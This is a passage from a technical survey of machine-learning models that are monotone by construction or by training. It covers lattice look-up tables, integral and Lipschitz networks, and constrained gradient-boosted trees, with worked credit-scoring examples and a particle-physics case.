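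*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) used the 2025 network as a baseline, with four hidden layers of 16 neurons. In one experiment, a rival method that leaves the network's form unrestricted and enforces the constraint during training had a lower average error. It also met the constraint in all ten runs, but this was checked only on a dense grid of points, whereas the sign-based network satisfies the constraint everywhere.

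## Other networks that are monotone by construction

Sign restrictions apply to individual weights, which deep inside a network have no meaning that a lender or doctor could check. Other designs restrict the model's outputs or slope instead. A lattice keeps the outputs in order at a grid of inputs. An integral network learns a function's slope, keeps it positive and integrates it. A Lipschitz network limits how steeply its output can fall, then adds an increasing linear term steep enough to cancel any fall.

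### Look-up tables with ordered values

A lattice is a look-up table that stores the model's outputs at the corners of a grid, and the model interpolates between those values. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) showed how to train such tables under monotonicity constraints.

Suppose a lender computes a creditworthiness score from income (x₁) and payment record (x₂), both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The smallest lattice has four values:

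| | Lowest income (x₁ = 0) | Highest income (x₁ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst record (x₂ = 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Best record (x₂ = 1) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

For everyone else, the score is a weighted average of the four, in which nearer corners count more:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.1(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + 0.4x₁(1 − x₂) + 0.3(1 − x₁)x₂ + 0.9x₁x₂.

At the centre, where both inputs are 0.5, each weight is ¼ and the score is 1.7/4 = 0.425.

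Checking this model for monotonicity takes four comparisons. Higher income raises the score for the worst record (0.4 ≥ 0.1) and the best (0.9 ≥ 0.3), and a better record raises it at the lowest income (0.3 ≥ 0.1) and the highest (0.9 ≥ 0.4). The corners settle the matter for every point between them because the slope in income is

∂f/∂x₁ = (1 − x₂)(0.4 − 0.1) + x₂(0.9 − 0.3),

a weighted average of the two income comparisons. If both differences are at least zero, so is the slope everywhere. If one of them were negative, the score would fall along that edge of the table. Gupta and colleagues prove the same for any number of inputs: a lattice is monotone in an input exactly when its neighbouring values are in order along that input.

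So the inequalities allow every monotone table, whereas a sign restriction can exclude monotone functions. The lender's formula multiplies out to 0.1 + 0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.3x₁x₂. If the top score were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the last coefficient would be −0.1, and a rule against negative coefficients would reject the model even though all four comparisons still hold.

With only two values per input, the score changes linearly when one input changes alone. A calibrator allows it to follow a curve instead. The calibrator is a piecewise-linear function that transforms one input before it reaches the table, and its heights are trained together with the table's values. If an income calibrator has heights of 0, 0.6 and 1 at incomes of 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000, an income of 45,000 enters the table as 0.5. The function is increasing if its heights are in increasing order, so the constraint is again a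 set of inequalities between neighbouring values. On a task of matching advertisements to searches, Gupta and colleagues' model needed 1,024 parameters without calibrators and 57 with them, at about the same accuracy.

A calibrator can also learn a number for each category, or for a missing value. Additional constraints can keep the score for a missing value between the scores for the lowest and highest recorded values. Even with these constraints, an applicant with a very bad record could gain by leaving the field blank.

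### Keeping the table in order during training

A gradient step can put the values out of order. Suppose one step moves the worst record's two scores to 0.20 at the lowest income and 0.16 at the highest. Projection replaces them with the closest values that satisfy the constraints, here 0.18 for both. For a calibrator, this is the isotonic regression problem that the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm solves. Projecting a table is harder because each value has neighbours in several directions.

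Gupta and colleagues found it impractical to do a full projection after every gradient step. Instead, they follow each step until it meets a constraint, then continue with the part of the step that does not cross it. The table stays monotone throughout, but its values sometimes get stuck short of the best ones the constraints permit. In their experience, later steps usually get them moving again. They also tried LightTouch, which handles a random selection of constraints at each step and projects onto all of them once, at the end.

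In one of their experiments, models were trained to predict whether two listings describe the same business, with 8,000 training examples and seven constrained inputs. The monotone lattice classified 81.9% of test cases correctly, compared with 81.4% for the same lattice without constraints and 81.2% for a random forest, which averages many unconstrained decision trees. The gain from the constraints was small but statistically significant.

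In a second task, ranking videos for YouTube, the offline test did not predict which model would do better in live use. On held-out click data, the unconstrained model ordered pairs of videos correctly about half a percentage point more often, but in live trials the constrained model scored higher on user engagement. Gupta and colleagues attribute the reversal to the click data, which covered mainly videos that the existing system already ranked highly. The unconstrained model had gained accuracy on those videos by ranking the others erratically, and a live system has to rank both.

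### The size of the table

A lattice with two grid points per input stores one value for every combination of low and high inputs, so D inputs require 2^D values. If every input is constrained to be monotone, those values must satisfy D × 2^(D−1) inequalities.

| Inputs | Values | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |
| 28 | 268 million | 3.8 billion |

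Gupta and colleagues say the practical limit is not much more than 20 inputs. A 16-input table took them about five hours to train on 20,000 examples, and most of that time was spent on the constraints.

Simplex interpolation makes a large table faster to use, but no smaller. It averages only D + 1 corners instead of all 2^D and needs the same inequalities to stay monotone. For 20 inputs, Gupta and colleagues measured 750 nanoseconds per prediction, compared with 12 milliseconds for the full average. The two methods can give different scores: at the centre of the lender's table, simplex interpolation uses only the corners 0.1 and 0.9 and returns 0.5 instead of 0.425. Accuracy on real tasks was nearly the same.

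To shrink it, Canini, Cotter and colleagues, in *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices*, add up many small lattices that each read a few inputs:

F(x) = α₀ + α₁f₁(x) + … + α_L f_L(x).

The weighted sum is monotone if every small lattice is monotone and the weights α₁ to α_L are non-negative. Fifty lattices with five inputs each have 50 × 32 = 1,600 values in total, however many inputs the problem has. The model needs fewer values because it ignores some interactions. If two inputs never share a lattice, the model can only add their separate effects.

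The modeller therefore has to decide which inputs belong together. The Crystals algorithm of Canini and colleagues first trains a four-value table on every pair of inputs and measures how much the effect of one depends on the other. In the lender's table, income adds 0.3 to the score for the worst record and 0.6 for the best, so the measure is (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09. It would be zero if income added the same amount for both records. The algorithm then groups inputs so that strongly interacting pairs share a lattice. On a task with 54 inputs, the ensemble was 0.25 to 0.30 percentage points more accurate than a random forest and took about a tenth of the time to evaluate.

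On another task, deciding whether to show an element of a web page, the monotone ensemble and the random forest both scored about 75.2% on test cases drawn the same way as the training data. On a broader sample from more countries, the monotone ensemble scored 91.2% and the random forest 90.5%. As with the YouTube videos, the constraints helped most where the training data represented the test cases poorly.

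### Deep lattice networks

Training a table for every pair becomes slow as inputs multiply. You, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions*, let the network learn the combinations instead. A typical deep lattice network has six layers:

1. calibrators for the original inputs;
2. a linear layer that mixes them, with non-negative weights for the constrained inputs and a separate, unrestricted set for the free ones;
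3. calibrators;
4. an ensemble of small lattices;
5. calibrators;
6. a final linear layer.

If any input to a lattice has a monotonicity constraint, the network also applies one to that lattice's output in every later layer. Each layer preserves order, so the whole network does too.

The layers between lattices are necessary for flexibility. You et al. prove that if lattices use the full average and read separate sets of inputs, stacking them directly gives nothing that a single large lattice could not compute. With simplex interpolation, a table with 1 at the corner (1, 1) and 0 elsewhere returns the smaller of its two inputs, and one with 0 at (0, 0) and 1 elsewhere returns the larger. A linear layer followed by two layers of these lattices can therefore reproduce Sill's min-max network and is a universal approximator of partially monotone functions. You et al. used the full average in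 their experiments, so this approximation result does not directly cover the networks they trained.

The gains over the simpler ensembles were modest. On Adult, a public dataset for predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, the deep network scored 86.08% with 40,549 parameters, and the Crystals ensemble scored 85.87% with 3,360. On a task of predicting human quality ratings, the deep network had a squared error of 1.2096, compared with 1.2109 for the ensemble, and was about 40 times larger. A ReLU network with non-negative weights had a higher error on the same task, 1.3939, probably because it can represent only convex functions. In later benchmarks by Sartor and colleagues, deep lattice networks did worse than plain sigmoid networks with non-negative weights on all five datasets.

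On the Adult dataset, both Canini and colleagues and You and colleagues required predicted income to increase with education, working hours, capital gains and, in their words, "the gender wage gap". Presumably the last constraint prevents the model from predicting a lower income for a man than for an otherwise identical woman. This may describe the labour market accurately, but the same constraint in a model that set loan terms would guarantee that no woman got better terms than an otherwise identical man.

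Modellers can build these networks with TensorFlow Lattice, an open-source package that *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) uses in its experiments. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) applies them to forecasting. It predicts a whole cumulative distribution function, which is monotone by definition. For example, the probability that demand stays below a given level cannot fall as the level rises.

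*How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) objects that lattices are computationally demanding with many inputs and produce step-like, unintuitive responses. The first objection is right for a single table, but ensembles largely solve the problem. The second is overstated, since interpolation leaves kinks in the response but no jumps. A more practical limitation is that calibrators clip inputs to a preset range, so the score doesn't respond to changes beyond it. In a single table, every parameter is the score of an identifiable kind of applicant. Stacking also loses this, the lattice's best feature, because the values in a middle layer have no such meaning.

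### Integrating a positive function

A function whose slope is always positive must increase. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, therefore train a network f to represent the slope and define the model as its integral:

F(x) = β + ∫₀ˣ f(t) dt.

The network f can have any architecture and weights of any sign, as long as its output stays positive. Its last activation ensures this by returning u + 1 for u > 0 and e^u otherwise.

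The model need not be convex, because its slope f can rise or fall as long as it stays positive. For example, if f(t) = e^(−t), the integral from 0 to x is 1 − e^(−x), which levels off. Every smooth increasing function is the integral of its slope plus a constant, so a network that can approximate any positive slope can approximate any such function. The model can also take inputs without a monotonicity constraint. An ordinary network of any kind turns them into a set of numbers h, and the model becomes β(h) + ∫₀ˣ f(t, h) dt.

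Since the integral of a neural network rarely has a simple formula, the computer estimates it by evaluating f at several points between 0 and x and taking a weighted sum. With three points, the estimate is

(x/6) × [f(0) + 4f(x/2) + f(x)].

For f(t) = e^(−t) and x = 2, this gives 0.869, and the exact answer is 0.865. Wehenkel and Louppe use Clenshaw–Curtis quadrature, which applies the same principle with more points, spaced more closely towards the ends of the interval. They used 20 to 100 points for most training runs and 100 for testing, so a single prediction can require 100 evaluations of the network. A graphics processor can do these in parallel if it has enough memory. Adding points doesn't increase the memory needed for training, because the gradient of the integral equals the integral of the gradient, which the computer can accumulate point by point.

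The estimate also weakens the guarantee. Suppose f is 0.1 everywhere except for a narrow peak of height 10 at t = 1. With three points, the estimate for x = 2 uses 0, 1 and 2, which include the peak, and gives 13.4. The estimate for x = 3 uses 0, 1.5 and 3, which miss the peak, and gives 0.3, even though the true integral has increased. Wehenkel and Louppe acknowledge that a fixed set of points can be inaccurate and deal with it by limiting how steep f can be. They found that fewer than 100 points were enough unless f became extremely steep. This is good practical evidence, but it does not prove that a given trained model has no violations. *Fixed Integral Neural Networks* (2023) avoids the problem with networks whose integral has an exact formula and whose output can be kept positive.

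One integral makes the model monotone in only one input. A modeller can add an integral for each constrained input, but then those inputs cannot interact, a further limitation that matters more for scoring people. For the school with two tests, the output should be 1 at (1, 1), a bare pass on both, and 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Suppose the output is a sum f(x₁, x₂) = a(x₁) + b(x₂) of increasing curves that is 0 at those last three points. Then f(2, 2) = f(2, 0) + f(0, 2) − f(0, 0) = 0. Since f(1, 1) cannot be higher than f(2, 2), the model cannot admit anyone who barely passes both tests.

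Wehenkel and Louppe used monotone functions for a different purpose, modeling complicated probability distributions. They needed functions that a computer could invert, and a strictly increasing function of one variable always has an inverse. Their network modeled the distributions better than the other monotone transformations on four of six datasets. They left a comparison with the usual methods for monotone prediction to later work.

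### Limiting the slope and adding a tilt

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, start with a network g that may go up or down but never too steeply. If changing any one input by δ changes g by at most λδ, each of its slopes lies between −λ and λ. Adding λ times each constrained input gives

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σᵢ xᵢ, with the sum over the constrained inputs,

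and the slope of f in each constrained input lies between 0 and 2λ. If λ = 1 and g falls with a slope of −0.8 as income rises, f still rises with a slope of 0.2.

A function with such a limit is called Lipschitz, and λ is its Lipschitz constant. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) measures the distance between two applicants as the sum of the absolute differences in their inputs, which lets every slope reach its limit independently. With ordinary straight-line distance, the squares of the slopes could add up to at most λ². The slopes of g in two constrained inputs could then not both be below −0.71λ, so f would have a slope of at least 0.29λ in at least one of them. The model's output would therefore have to depend on at least one of the two inputs, even if neither was useful for prediction.

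Training enforces the limit by rescaling the weights. In one version Nolte and colleagues describe, every weight in the first layer lies between −λ and λ, and the absolute values of the weights entering each later neuron add up to at most 1. A change of δ in one input then changes each first-layer neuron by at most λδ, and no later layer can magnify the change. Weights in any layer can still be negative.

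With ReLU, the weight rule can make a network's slopes smaller than the limit requires. For example, |x| respects the limit when λ = 1, and the natural way to build it is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two output weights add up to 2, so the rule halves them and the network computes only half of |x|. This is a serious problem for a monotone network, because f can be flat in a constrained input only if g falls at exactly the maximum rate. Nolte and colleagues therefore use GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within small groups of neurons. Given x and −x, it puts the larger one last, and the next layer can pass that value on with a weight of 1, which gives |x| exactly. With GroupSort and the weight rule above, the networks can approximate any monotone function whose slopes respect the limits. Nolte and colleagues also propose a rule that rescales each column of the weight matrix separately.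 It trained well, but the approximation theorem does not cover it.

The weak point is the choice of λ, because a value that is too small prevents the model from reproducing an abrupt change in risk, while one that is too large makes the network more flexible but also more sensitive to noise. Kitouni and colleagues also warn about constrained inputs that move together. If one input is always the negative of another in the data and the modeller requires the output to increase with both, the problem has no well-defined solution, and the network gives poor results.

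The limit on slopes also makes the model more robust. Suppose λ = 1 and an applicant's score is 0.3 above the cut-off. Changes in the free inputs that add up to less than 0.3 cannot reverse the decision, and neither can changes in any inputs that add up to less than 0.15. This holds for both deliberate manipulation and measurement error. The limit gives little protection against an attacker who can easily alter an input by several units.

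### Selecting collisions at CERN

The Lipschitz design came out of a problem in particle physics. Protons at the Large Hadron Collider collide 40 million times a second, and the sensors produce more than 100 terabytes of data a second, far more than anyone can store. Each experiment has to immediately select which collisions to keep, and the data it discards can't be recovered.

The LHCb experiment looks for particles containing a beauty or charm quark, which typically travel about a centimetre before they decay. A decay far from the collision point is therefore a promising sign, and so is high momentum in the particles it produces. But extreme values of both more often come from background, such as particles striking the detector or tracks reconstructed from signals that don't belong to a real particle.

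Kitouni and colleagues found that an unconstrained network learned to reject candidates with the largest distances. This was the best policy on the simulated training data, because few known particles of this type live long enough to travel that far. But it would also discard evidence of an unknown long-lived particle, which is the kind of thing the physicists hope to find. Because no training set can include examples of undiscovered particles, they instead imposed the principle that "outliers are better" as a monotonicity constraint. LHCb adopted the constrained network as its main data-selection algorithm and was using it to collect data in 2022.

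This is among the best arguments for a built-in guarantee, because the constraint deliberately overrides a real pattern in the training data and must hold in the region with no examples to test it on. Both conditions can also arise when a lender imposes a constraint for ethical reasons.

### Designs from 2024 to 2026

Kim and Lee introduced scalable monotonic networks in 2024. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) describes them as partially connected networks for larger numbers of inputs. Sartor and colleagues' benchmarks partly support the claim about larger inputs. The scalable network beat both the Lipschitz network and the deep lattice on Blog Feedback, the dataset with the most inputs (280), but had no consistent lead on datasets with fewer inputs.

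Monotone Kolmogorov–Arnold networks extend the calibrator to the whole network. Each connection has a learned curve instead of a single weight, and each neuron adds up the curves that reach it. If all the curves are non-decreasing, so is the network. One way to keep a curve non-decreasing is to order its heights, as in a calibrator. The first-layer curves of a free input can have any shape.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which says that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. The theorem does not guarantee that the one-variable functions can all be increasing when the target is, so it does not establish that the monotone version is a universal approximator. A simpler argument is that increasing curves can imitate sigmoids, so with enough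 layers these networks can do whatever a sigmoid network with non-negative weights can. In the 2026 tests by Krasnov and colleagues, they performed about as well as smooth min-max networks, so the extra parameters on each connection have not yet shown a clear benefit.

Other recent work deals with histories, such as a borrower's card balance over the past year. Each month, Tan's model updates an average that gives recent months more weight and the highest balance so far. Raising the balance in any month cannot lower either number, and the predicted risk is an increasing function of both. Tan also cites a credit bureau's 2024 patent on recurrent networks with restricted weights for credit risk.

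Researchers usually evaluate a monotone network by comparing it with an unconstrained one. Tan makes the useful criticism that the fair comparison is with constrained boosted trees fed hand-made monotone summaries, such as the average balance over six months, because lenders can already get the guarantee that way. On synthetic data, the learned summaries improved AUC by up to 0.019 over a fixed set of hand-made ones that did not suit the problem. They differed from the strongest hand-made alternative by at most 0.004.

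### Choosing between the designs

The designs differ more in what they can handle than in accuracy.

| Design | Guarantee | Scale | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lattice | exact | about 20 inputs at most | slow, because of the number of inequalities |
| Lattice ensemble | exact | tested with 90 inputs | needs a good grouping of inputs |
| Deep lattice network | exact | tested with 280 inputs | projection after every step, and many settings to tune |
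| Integral network | exact for the integral, approximate for the computed score | one constrained input per integral, any number of free ones | standard methods, but many evaluations per prediction |
| Lipschitz network | exact | tested with 280 inputs | rescaling of weights, and a suitable λ |
| Monotone Kolmogorov–Arnold network | exact if every curve is in order | several parameters for each connection | little evidence so far |

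For a credit model with many constrained inputs, the Lipschitz network is probably the easiest of these to adopt, since it needs only rescaled weights, a different activation and one added term. A small lattice is better if a regulator or loan officer has to inspect the model, because they can read the scores directly from the table. The integral network suits problems with a single constrained quantity, such as the level in a probability forecast, but the modeller should check that its numerical error is small enough.

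## Monotone decision trees and boosting

A lender that uses boosted trees instead of a neural network can get an exact guarantee of monotonicity by changing one setting. In XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used open-source libraries for gradient boosting, the modeller supplies a list with 1 for each input that should have an increasing effect, −1 for a decreasing effect and 0 for no constraint. The software then restricts how it grows each tree.

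### How a tree keeps its values in order

The software grows a tree from the top down. At each node, it tries many possible splits, such as income below or above 50,000, and calculates the best value for the cases on each side. With squared error and no other penalties, this value is the average of their targets. The software then chooses the split with the largest gain, or reduction in training error.

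A monotonicity constraint adds three rules, which appear almost word for word in the source file XGBoost's *split_evaluator.h*:

- If a split on a constrained input puts the two values in the wrong order, its gain is set to minus infinity, so the software never chooses it.
- After an allowed split on a constrained input, the midpoint of the two values becomes an upper bound for the lower side and a lower bound for the higher side.
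- Later nodes inherit these bounds, and any value outside them moves to the nearest bound.

Suppose the output is a creditworthiness score that should increase with income, and a split on income gives 0.2 for low earners and 0.6 for high earners. The order is right, so the software allows the split. It then divides the high earners by payment record, and the averages are 0.1 for bad records and 0.8 for good ones. Without bounds, a low earner with a bad record would score 0.2, and a pay rise could reduce that to 0.1. The software prevents this by making 0.4, the midpoint of 0.2 and 0.6, the minimum score for high earners and the maximum for low earners. The 0.1 therefore becomes 0.4.

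The general proof is similar. Two applicants who differ only in income take the same path through the tree until a split on income separates them, if one ever does. After that split, every value the lower earner can reach is at or below the midpoint, and every value the higher earner can reach is at or above it. Later splits can only tighten these bounds.

A boosted model adds up many such trees, F(x) = c + η Σₘ tₘ(x), where η is a positive learning rate. As with an ensemble of lattices, no term falls when income rises, so F cannot fall either. In a default model, F is usually the log-odds, and converting log-odds to a probability preserves the order. Requiring every tree to be monotone is stricter than necessary, since a rise in one tree could outweigh a fall in another, but it means the software doesn't have to compare trees.

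### Why midpoints constrain too much

Now suppose the tree leaves the high earners at 0.6 and instead splits 100 low earners by payment record. The 75 with bad records average 0.1 and the 25 with good records average 0.5. The bound cuts the 0.5 to 0.4, although 0.5 would still have been below the 0.6 that every high earner scores. With the cut, the split reduces total squared error by 2.75 instead of 3.0, so the software may choose a less informative split. Later trees can correct some of the error.

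A midpoint has the advantage that it never needs revising once set, so each side of the tree can grow independently. If the software allowed a prediction of 0.5 for low earners, it would also have to ensure that no later split took a high earner below 0.5.

*A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) proposed two methods that do this extra bookkeeping. LightGBM now offers them as "intermediate" and "advanced", and its default, "basic", is the midpoint rule. The paper's example of the difference can be adapted to lending. A split on income gives 0.3 for low earners and 0.6 for high earners. The tree then splits the high earners by payment record, giving 0.5 for bad records and 0.8 for good ones. The next split isolates low earners with good records, whose true average is 0.7.

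| Method | Upper bound for these applicants | Bound | Value they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | midpoint of the original income split | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Intermediate | lowest current value among all high earners | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advanced | lowest current value among high earners with good records | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The advanced method gets the right answer because a pay rise alone would take these applicants to 0.8, never to 0.5.

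The intermediate method stores one upper and one lower bound for each leaf. After every split below a constrained one, the software goes back up the tree, checks the opposite branches and tightens their bounds where necessary. The advanced method stores separate bounds for each feature and threshold. It can also loosen bounds, for example when the high earners' single value of 0.6 splits into 0.5 and 0.8.

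Auguste and colleagues also noticed that the software overestimates the gain from an early split on a constrained input, because it ignores how much the new bounds will restrict later splits. They therefore multiply that gain by a factor that depends on depth. With their penalty parameter set to 2, the factor is zero on the first two levels, then 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 on the next three. (In practice they add a tiny amount to the factor, so that the tree can still split if only constrained inputs are available.)

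The tests used the Adult income data, with predictions constrained never to fall as age, years of education or weekly working hours rose. Compared with the basic method, the best combination of looser bounds and a penalty reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% near the model's best point. With many trees, some test measures fell below those of the basic method, because looser bounds leave more room for overfitting. The intermediate method took about as long as the basic one. The advanced method took up to twice as long and improved little on the intermediate method with a penalty.

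According to LightGBM's *Parameters* documentation, each step up to a more advanced constraint method "should significantly improve the results". One experiment on small trees is weak evidence for that, though Auguste and colleagues expect larger gains with bigger trees. The intermediate method is still a sensible choice because it adds almost no training time.

Tight bounds are probably not the main reason monotonicity constraints reduce accuracy in practice. Koklev also tested CatBoost, a third library, which applies the same test at every node on a level and shrinks leaf values after each round to preserve the order. The largest loss was on Polish bankruptcy data with 41 constrained inputs, where the constraints raised the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes) by 12.7% in XGBoost, 12.9% in LightGBM and 13.0% in CatBoost. If midpoint bounds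 were the main cause, CatBoost should have done noticeably better. The similar figures suggest that some of the constraints were wrong for these data, or that there were too many for about 7,000 training firms. The AUC on the same data fell by only 2.0% to 2.9%, so a lender that sets prices from predicted probabilities should check those probabilities directly.

### Gaps in the guarantee

The proof assumes that every input has a known place in the order, but a missing value has none. According to XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software learns during training which branch missing values take. Applicants who leave out their income may therefore count as high earners in one tree and low earners in the next. As with a lattice, leaving the field blank can then improve an applicant's score.

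LightGBM's *Advanced Topics* describes a setting that also treats zeros as missing values. It is off by default and should stay off for an input such as the number of late payments, where zero is the best possible value.

Categorical inputs have no order to constrain. XGBoost's *Categorical Data* describes splits that test whether a value belongs to a set of categories, so a split can group "paid on time" with "two months late" and separate both from "one month late". LightGBM's documentation rules out monotonicity constraints on categorical features. Payment status therefore has to enter the model as an ordered number, and the numbering must stay the same after training. XGBoost's documentation gives an example in R where the numbering changes. If the training data contain categories a, b and c, R numbers them 1, 2 and 3, but if new data contain only a and c, then c becomes 2. If payment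 status were renumbered this way, an applicant two months late would get the score for one month late, and the constraint could not detect the error.

Some options conflict with the constraint:

- LightGBM can fit a linear formula in each leaf instead of a constant. It then enforces the constraint when choosing splits but not when fitting the formulas, so the guarantee no longer holds.
- LightGBM refuses to combine constraints with quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile instead of an average, according to an error message in the forum thread *Quantile loss function in lightGBM*. The likely reason is that the library recalculates leaf values after growing each tree, which could push them past their bounds.
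- XGBoost's faster training methods consider only a limited number of thresholds for each input. The tutorial XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* warns that the constraint may eliminate all of them, which makes trees unnecessarily shallow, and suggests increasing the number of thresholds. This affects accuracy but not the guarantee.

Since version 3.4.0, XGBoost can also constrain trees that predict several outputs, such as the risk of default within one year and within five. If a split suits one output but violates the monotonicity constraint on another, XGBoost keeps the split and gives both sides the same value for the second output. Without regularisation or inherited bounds, that value is the weighted average that isotonic regression would produce for two groups.

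### Limiting which inputs can interact

Even in a monotone model, the size of an input's effect can vary with the other inputs. A late payment might add 0.1 to the log-odds of default for a 60-year-old and 0.9 for a 25-year-old. An interaction constraint can prevent this. The modeller divides the inputs into groups, and two inputs may appear in the same branch of a tree only if they share a group.

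Suppose income, debts and late payments form one group and age is on its own. No tree then combines age with anything else, so the model has the form

F = g(income, debts, late payments) + h(age).

A late payment now adds the same amount to the log-odds at every age, and a plot of h shows the entire direct effect of age. A constraint on age is therefore much easier to check or explain to a regulator. XGBoost's *Feature Interaction Constraints* lists regulation as one reason to exclude an interaction even when it improves predictions. It also lists reducing noise, since deep trees can pick up accidental combinations.

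Overlapping groups can allow two features in the same branch even when no group contains both. With the groups {income, debts} and {debts, age}, a tree may split on income and then on debts. According to XGBoost's documentation, it may then split on age, because age shares a group with debts. The documentation page *interaction_constraints*, from the machine-learning platform H2O, notes that H2O's boosting algorithm checks the whole branch and XGBoost does not. Anyone who needs strict separation should avoid overlapping groups.

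An interaction constraint does not stop a model from using proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about a sensitive attribute. Perpetual's software tutorial *Fairness-Aware Credit Scoring* uses such a constraint to keep sex from interacting with other inputs in the Adult data. It presents this as a way to limit proxy discrimination but shows no results. The claim is doubtful, because the model also uses an input called "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife", and this input can still interact with every input except sex.

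### Editing an additive model after training

If each input is in its own group, each tree uses only one input and the boosted model becomes a generalized additive model. The explainable boosting machine, part of the open-source package InterpretML, is a model of this kind. It uses small boosted trees to build a curve for each input and, by default, adds terms for some pairs of inputs.

An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each input, so the modeller can train it without constraints and then repair any curve that violates monotonicity. InterpretML's documentation for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* describes a function that does this by isotonic regression and, by default, keeps the average prediction on the training data unchanged. The function does not alter the terms for pairs of inputs. If the model has a term for income and age together, its output may still fall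 with income at some ages after the income curve has been repaired. The modeller therefore has to exclude every pair that contains the constrained input.

InterpretML can also apply constraints during training, but its developers recommend editing the model afterward in most cases. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers behind explainable boosting machines, explained in *Monotone models*, a GitHub discussion started by Garve, that a model can use a correlated input to undo a constraint. His example was a feature that appears in the data twice, with only one copy constrained.

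Suppose two credit bureaus, A and B, report the same number of late payments for every borrower. In the training data, the best-fitting contributions to the log-odds of default are 0 for no late payments, 0.5 for one and 0.3 for two, and equal numbers of borrowers have one and two. The possible results include the following, before any adjustment to the average:

| Approach | Curve for A | Curve for B | Total |
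|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0, 0.25, 0.15 | 0, 0.25, 0.15 | 0, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Constraint on A during training | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, −0.2 | 0, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Editing A afterwards | 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0.25, 0.15 | 0, 0.45, 0.35 |
| Editing both afterwards | 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.4 |

Constrained training satisfies the formal definition, since raising A's count with B's fixed never lowers the risk. But real borrowers' counts rise together, and the second late payment still lowers their predicted risk exactly as before. Editing only A's curve does not solve the problem either, but it leaves the dip in B's curve where it was in the unconstrained model, so a modeller who inspects the curves is more likely to recognise it as the same pattern and edit both.

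Garve objected that editing overrides what the model has learned, and that users should deal with correlated inputs themselves. Editing also generally doesn't produce the most accurate monotone additive model, because the other curves were fitted alongside the original curve and do not readjust after the edit. Constrained training lets them readjust, but this also means they can undo the constraint. Nobody in the discussion measured the difference in accuracy.

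Caruana agreed that constrained training is best for users who need every input to be monotone, as some regulated firms do. The developers also accept it where the true relationship is certain to be monotone, as in some physical systems. Ordinary boosted trees mix several inputs in each tree, so they have no separate curves to edit. A modeller who uses them should instead look for inputs that are closely correlated with a constrained one, and either constrain those too or remove them.

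## Penalties during training and proofs after it

A modeller can also leave a neural network's architecture unrestricted and add a penalty for monotonicity violations to its training loss. The penalty makes violations rarer but does not rule them out, so a solver then has to prove that none remain. Networks that are monotone by construction need no such proof, but their architecture limits what they can learn or how they train.

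### Penalising negative slopes

Suppose the output of a network f should increase with each input in a set S. The basic penalty measures the slopes at n sample points x₁ to xₙ:

R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_{k in S} max(0, −∂f/∂xₖ(xᵢ))².

A slope of 0.3 adds nothing to the sum, while a slope of −0.3 adds 0.09. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λR(f), where the modeller chooses the weight λ. The penalty depends only on the network's output, so it can be computed at sample points whose outcomes are unknown.

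A small example shows why a penalty of zero guarantees so little. Let x be an applicant's income, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let the creditworthiness score be

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 0.5) + 3 ReLU(x − 0.6).

The slope is 2 up to an income of 0.5, −1 between 0.5 and 0.6, and 2 above 0.6. The slope is 2 at the sample points 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so the penalty is zero, yet the score falls from 1.0 to 0.9 as income rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The penalty also has no direct influence on incomes outside the sampled range. Even if a sample point lands in the dip, training will keep the dip if it reduces the fitting loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

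Squaring adds a further weakness, since a slope of −0.01 incurs a penalty of only 0.0001. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu and colleagues found that the squared penalty always left the lowest slope slightly below zero, so they added a small positive constant to push slopes a little above zero.

### Pairs, multipliers and fitted lines

The "hints" that Sill and Abu-Mostafa proposed in 1996 penalise pairs of points instead of slopes. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, the method fits a Gaussian distribution to the training inputs and draws random pairs from it. If x′ is the higher point of a pair, the penalty is max(0, f(x) − f(x′))². In the example, the penalty for the pair 0.5 and 0.6 is 0.01. The penalty for 0.4 and 0.7 is zero because their scores, 0.8 and 1.1, are in the right order, so a pair that spans a dip can miss it. Penalising pairs also works for models without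 useful slopes, such as trees.

*PenDer* (Gupta, Marla and colleagues, 2021) measures slopes at the training points and gives each point its own multiplier, which starts at zero and grows after every round in which the slope there is still negative. The loss includes the multiplier times the size of the violation, without squaring. With a multiplier of 5, a slope of −0.01 adds 0.05 to the loss, instead of the 0.0001 from an unweighted squared penalty, so removing even this small violation lowers the loss noticeably.

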